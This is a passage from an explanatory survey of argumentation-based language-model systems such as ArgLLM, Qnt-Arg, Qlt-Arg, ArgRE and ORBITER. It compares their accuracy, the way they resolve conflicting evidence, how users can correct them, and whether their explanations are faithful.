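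A model that writes many arguments will often repeat itself, which distorts the scores. In the earlier example, two separate objections to North, at 0.2 each, together sent the truck South under DF-QuAD. One such objection alone would leave North ahead, but a model could send the truck South by giving it twice in different words. ARGORA discards a new argument if its wording is too similar to the existing ones. This catches paraphrases, but not two differently worded arguments that rest on the same report.

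### What the graph adds to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM with models from 2023 and 2024 on general, strategic and medical claims, 500 of each. A version of ArgLLM was the most accurate method in only six of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o, the largest model they tried, judged 85% of the medical claims correctly when asked directly and 82% when asked only for its confidence in each claim. ArgLLM reached 83% with one level of arguments and 80% with two when each claim started at the model's own estimate, but only 74% and 76% from a neutral start. The arguments therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy of the model's own estimates, and were less accurate when used without them.

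Han and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models. They collected 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates, including whether a reply changed someone's mind on an internet forum, which side won over more of a live audience, and whether the petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. They removed any statement of the result from the transcripts.

For each speaker, Qnt-Arg has a language model read the whole transcript and write an argument from that person's perspective. At a second level, the model writes one support and one attack per speaker, each aimed at any of the first-level arguments. The model scores each argument's validity and its relevance to its target separately. A decision model, which returns scores for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, provides the claim's starting score. DF-QuAD with weighted attacks and supports then gives the verdict.

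| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral start and one combined score per argument | 72.37% |
| Language model answering directly | 74.38% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral start | 74.75% |
| Language model reading Qnt-Arg's graph | 75.07% |
| Majority of five answers from the language model | 76.44% |
| Decision model answering directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 78.41% |

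Qnt-Arg leads ArgLLM by almost 14 points, but part of that gap comes from ArgLLM's neutral start and combined scores, not its arguments. When Qnt-Arg has the same disadvantages (second row), it still leads by 7.7 points. This is good evidence that taking arguments from the actual speakers works better than asking a model for one reason on each side.

Much of the remaining advantage comes from the starting score. With a neutral starting score, the full graph was right in only about eight more cases than the language model answering directly. Accuracy was 75.30% when the language model supplied the starting score and 78.41% when the decision model did. But when the decision model also scored the arguments and relations, accuracy fell to 76.53%, slightly below its own accuracy with no graph.

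The best evidence for the formal computation is the row in which a language model reads the graph. The model received the same arguments, relations, weights and starting score as DF-QuAD but got about 73 fewer cases right. Once a system has built a good graph, it should compute the verdict from it rather than prompt a model for an overall judgment. The model ran with extended reasoning turned off, though, and might read the graph better with it on.

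Qnt-Arg helped only when the decision model was unsure. When that model's confidence in its answer was at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The net loss of 8 is the reported 0.63 points, so this group had about 1,270 cases. Qnt-Arg was right in 31 more cases overall, so it must have gained 39 among the other 900 or so, an improvement of about four points. An agent could therefore skip the graph when it is already confident, which would also save most of the model calls. That rule would need testing on new debates, because the 0.8 threshold comes from the same data.

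Even the overall lead over the decision model is small, and it varies by task. On Supreme Court cases, a majority vote of five direct answers scored 83.6%, compared with 81.0% for Qnt-Arg. On Wikipedia's debates about deleting articles, Qnt-Arg and the decision model both scored 97.8%. The second level of arguments added little, since Qnt-Arg reached 78.32% with only one level.

### When the evidence does not conflict

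Han and colleagues designed a second method, Qlt-Arg, for checking claims against retrieved documents. It treats each passage as an argument. A language model finds pairs of passages that contradict each other, a decision model rates how credible each passage is, and the more credible passage in each pair attacks the other. The program then computes the grounded extension, which is the set of accepted passages, and gives the language model this list along with all the passages and their ratings.

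In one example, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A report's headline says it did, but the body says the man tore his oesophagus by vomiting. Given only the passages, the language model answered "yes". The decision model rated the body at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the grounded extension excluded the headline, and the language model then correctly answered "no".

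Such cases are uncommon. The next table gives results for three datasets, with ten retrieved passages per question. The first row shows how often the grounded extension contained every passage, in which case the list of accepted passages gave the model no information.

| | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension accepts every passage | 73.11% | 81.91% | 93.50% |
| Accuracy of ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
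| Accuracy of the language model reading the passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| Accuracy of the decision model reading the passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| Accuracy of Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Accuracy of Qlt-Arg only when the extension excludes a passage | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

Restricting Qlt-Arg to questions where the extension excludes at least one argument made it more accurate than the language model alone on all three datasets, though only by 0.17 points on CONFACT. This fits the debate results, because a semantics resolves conflicts and so helps little when there are none or when the model already answers correctly without it.

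The exception is CONFACT, where Qlt-Arg did better without the restriction. The credibility ratings probably explain this, because they still carry information when the extension accepts everything. The language model scored 78.23% with neither the ratings nor the list of accepted passages, 78.52% with only the ratings, 76.72% with only the list, and 80.33% with both. The list can therefore mislead a model that isn't given the reasons the other passages were rejected.

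Qlt-Arg can accept every passage even when two of them contradict each other, because it adds no attack between contradictory passages with the same rating. It shares this fault with ties with *Using arguments for making decisions*. The language model then has to resolve the contradiction by itself.

### Negotiated requirements and a courier's next stop

The systems so far mostly judge claims. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses grounded semantics to decide which requirements a software project should adopt. Five language-model agents represent safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and legal responsibility. They negotiate in pairs, and each proposal, critique and refinement becomes an argument. A critique attacks the proposal it objects to, and a refinement attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers.

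Their main example concerns a self-driving car that must combine the readings of its sensors:

1. The safety agent proposes allowing 500 milliseconds for a thorough check.
2. The efficiency agent objects that the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds.
3. The safety agent suggests a fast path for ordinary cases and a slow one for anomalies.
4. The efficiency agent objects that the slow path must not hold up the fast one.
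5. The safety agent revises the design to meet this objection.
6. The efficiency agent accepts the revision, which also attacks its own first objection.

Nothing attacks the last two arguments, so the grounded extension contains both. It also contains the original 500-millisecond proposal, because the accepted arguments defeat its two attackers, the first critique and the first refinement. Cheng and colleagues treat the revived proposal as a record of the original intention and later merge it with the final design. A simpler repair would make each refinement attack every earlier version, not just the latest one. The current rule could bring back a requirement that both sides had abandoned.

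Three raters scored how well each system justified its requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. ArgRE averaged 4.32, and the same system without argumentation averaged 3.07. The raters saw ArgRE's graph and a trace of each decision but only a list of requirements from the other version, so the comparison shows that giving raters some explanation scores higher than giving them none. The raters agreed only weakly with each other. ArgRE could trace only 41% of its accepted requirements all the way back to a proposal.

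Argumentation may have reduced how many regulatory clauses ArgRE's requirements covered. They covered 84.7% of the applicable clauses, compared with 98.2% without argumentation, although the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to proposals that satisfied certain clauses but were replaced by versions that did not restate those clauses.

The graphs from these pairwise talks had no cycles, so grounded and preferred semantics gave the same result. When the researchers added a round between pairs, some conflicts had no winner. In the driving case, the fast design exceeded the sustainability agent's limit on power. Grounded semantics accepted neither requirement and left the conflict for a person to resolve, while preferred semantics with a priority for safety kept the fast design. Grounded semantics, the more cautious choice, again achieved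 less, with 78.3% coverage across the projects compared with 86.2% under preferred semantics.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITER*, study which of a courier's waiting orders to serve next, a decision much closer to the relief agent's. Nine simple rules and trained models each rank the orders. A language model receives a summary of where the rankings disagree and calls tools to gather evidence about the leading orders. Before each call, it must name two rival orders and the finding that would change the comparison between them. A second model, the critic, reviews the choice and may ask for further comparisons until the budget for evidence runs out.

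In one case from Shanghai, six of the nine rankings put first an order 376 metres away that was due in eight minutes. Two put first an order 62 metres away, with several more orders nearby. The model checked whether the courier could serve the nearer order first. Doing so would add only 13 metres, and the courier would still reach the urgent order in under four minutes. ORBITER chose the nearer order, as the courier had.

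Asking only questions that could change the choice resembles the test of relevance for incomplete graphs. But ORBITER does not use formal argumentation; it has no attack relation or semantics. It labels an order "contested" if there is evidence both for and against it, however strong each side is, and the language model then chooses the next step. The budget, whose size Li and colleagues do not state, only limits how much evidence ORBITER may collect. ORBITER does not weigh the value of an answer against the amount of budget needed to get it.

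ORBITER matched the courier's actual next stop in 51.5% to 59% of cases across four cities. On average, it was 4.6 percentage points (9.2%) more accurate than the best single competitor. Replacing the language model and its evidence with a weighted combination of the nine rankings lowered accuracy by about 6%, while removing the rankings lowered it by 38%. Most of the performance therefore came from the specialised rankings. Because accuracy was measured against the courier's choices, a better route than the courier's would count as a mistake. No one has tested whether an attack graph would improve such an agent.

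### What a user can change

Developers often argue that these systems are worth using even without a gain in accuracy, because a user can inspect the graph and correct it. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version of ArgLLM for yes-or-no questions. Before the graph is built, the user can choose the semantics, one or two levels of arguments, and up to four supporters and four attackers per argument. Afterwards, the user can change the confidence in an argument with a slider, or add supporters and attackers directly or through a chat. The user can also upload documents for the model to draw on.

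Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never move the result in the wrong direction under DF-QuAD. This property resembles the monotonicity described earlier but also covers arguments that the user adds. In one of their examples, a user notices a fallacy in an objection and lowers its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the result from "false" to "true".

The guarantee covers the direction of the change, not its size. Because DF-QuAD saturates, discrediting one of two certain objections has no effect. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee, in which every such change has some effect.

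A user who uses the slider to set a plainly false argument's confidence to 0 may also find that the argument still influences the claim. If it has a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.3, DF-QuAD raises its strength to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. To remove its influence, the user must also reduce the supporter's strength.

Users can also contest a decision by adjusting the weights that set how much one argument affects another. Yin and colleagues (2025), whose weighted formulas Han and colleagues use, study this approach. Before the driver reports, the relief agent's score for North is 0.7 × (1 − 0.6w), where w is the weight of the attack from "down". At full weight the score is 0.28, and North beats South only if w is below about 0.48. A user who wants to send the truck North can therefore argue for a weight below that threshold. The weight of 0.5 used earlier, for a river that the truck might ford,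 is slightly too high.

None of these controls can distinguish a correction from a mistake. A user who hopes to reach North could instead lower the satellite report from 0.6 to 0.2 without any evidence. North would then score 0.56, and the truck would leave for a bridge that may be down. The formal rules against wishful thinking apply only to the arguments in the graph, so they would not prevent this edit. Logging each change and the reason for it would at least let someone else review the changes.

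In ArgLLM-App, a correction changes only the graph the user is viewing, so the model may repeat the error in the next case. ArgEval applies a correction to the shared graph, so it affects every later patient who meets the argument's condition. In a case study by Dejl and colleagues, a correction prompted by a single patient substantially improved the system's performance. A wrong correction would also affect every later patient who meets the condition, so a hospital would need to control who can make corrections.

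### Whether the explanations are faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual basis for a decision. A language model's written reasoning may not be faithful, because it can leave out factors that influenced the answer. Freedman and colleagues call ArgLLM's explanations faithful because the verdict follows from the graph by a fixed calculation. Jin and colleagues use this property to measure each argument's influence by deleting its link to the argument above it and recomputing the score. If the relief agent did this with the driver's report, DF-QuAD's score for North would fall from 0.616 to 0.28, so the report accounts for 0.336 of the original score.

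This claim holds only when the calculation determines the final answer. In LLM-ASPIC+, ArgCheck and Qlt-Arg, a language model answers after reading the accepted arguments, but its answer may not depend on them. The graph then shows which arguments the model received, but not how it used them. ARGORA has a similar weakness when its judge disagrees with the graph. If the judge is confident enough, the program looks for one link whose removal makes the graph produce the judge's answer. The edited graph entails that answer, but the program chose the edit to match the judge's opinion, and the graph doesn't explain why the judge held it.

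Even when the calculation determines the verdict, it explains only how the verdict follows from the graph. In one of Han and colleagues' debates, on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the question was whether the side in favour would win over more of the audience. The decision model gave this a starting score of 0.385, and the graph raised it to 0.526, which gave the correct verdict. Without two of the rebuttals, the score would have been 0.492 and the verdict wrong. A user can learn all this from the graph, but not why the decision model started at 0.385, why the language model wrote those rebuttals, or what the language model left out.

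These hidden choices can matter more than the visible calculation. Freedman and colleagues tried several wordings of their instructions and found large differences in accuracy with the same model and data. Two graphs built from different wordings could lead to different verdicts, even if each graph fully explained its own. An agent could check for this by building the graph several times and treating the decision as doubtful if the verdict changes. This would reveal an unstable verdict, but not an error the model makes every time.

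There is also little evidence that such explanations help the people who read them. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to assess explanations for ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each explanation filled in a template with two findings from a statistical model. One template listed findings that supported the diagnosis, another described what would have pointed to a different diagnosis, and a third ruled out the alternatives. The physicians liked the first kind best and found the explanations reasonably easy to understand, but most would not have used a similar explanation with a colleague.

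In interviews, the physicians said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked seeing the same types of argument for every patient, however simple or difficult the case. Their own explanations followed similar patterns, such as listing symptoms or excluding other diagnoses, so the form of the arguments was probably not the main problem.

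The study involved no language model or argument graph, and eight people are too few to settle much. In most cases, all the physicians who answered agreed on the right diagnosis, so the study could not show whether the explanations improve decisions. Its findings still suggest that a graph should show physicians how often arguments with a given strength turn out to be right. In ArgLLM, a strength of 0.85 is only the model's rating of its own argument, although it looks like a measure of reliability.

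ArgEval partly closes the other gap by linking each treatment to the guideline passages from which the model drew its arguments. A doctor can compare an argument with its source without knowing why the model wrote it. However, the doctor still has to read the guideline to find out whether the model overlooked an objection.
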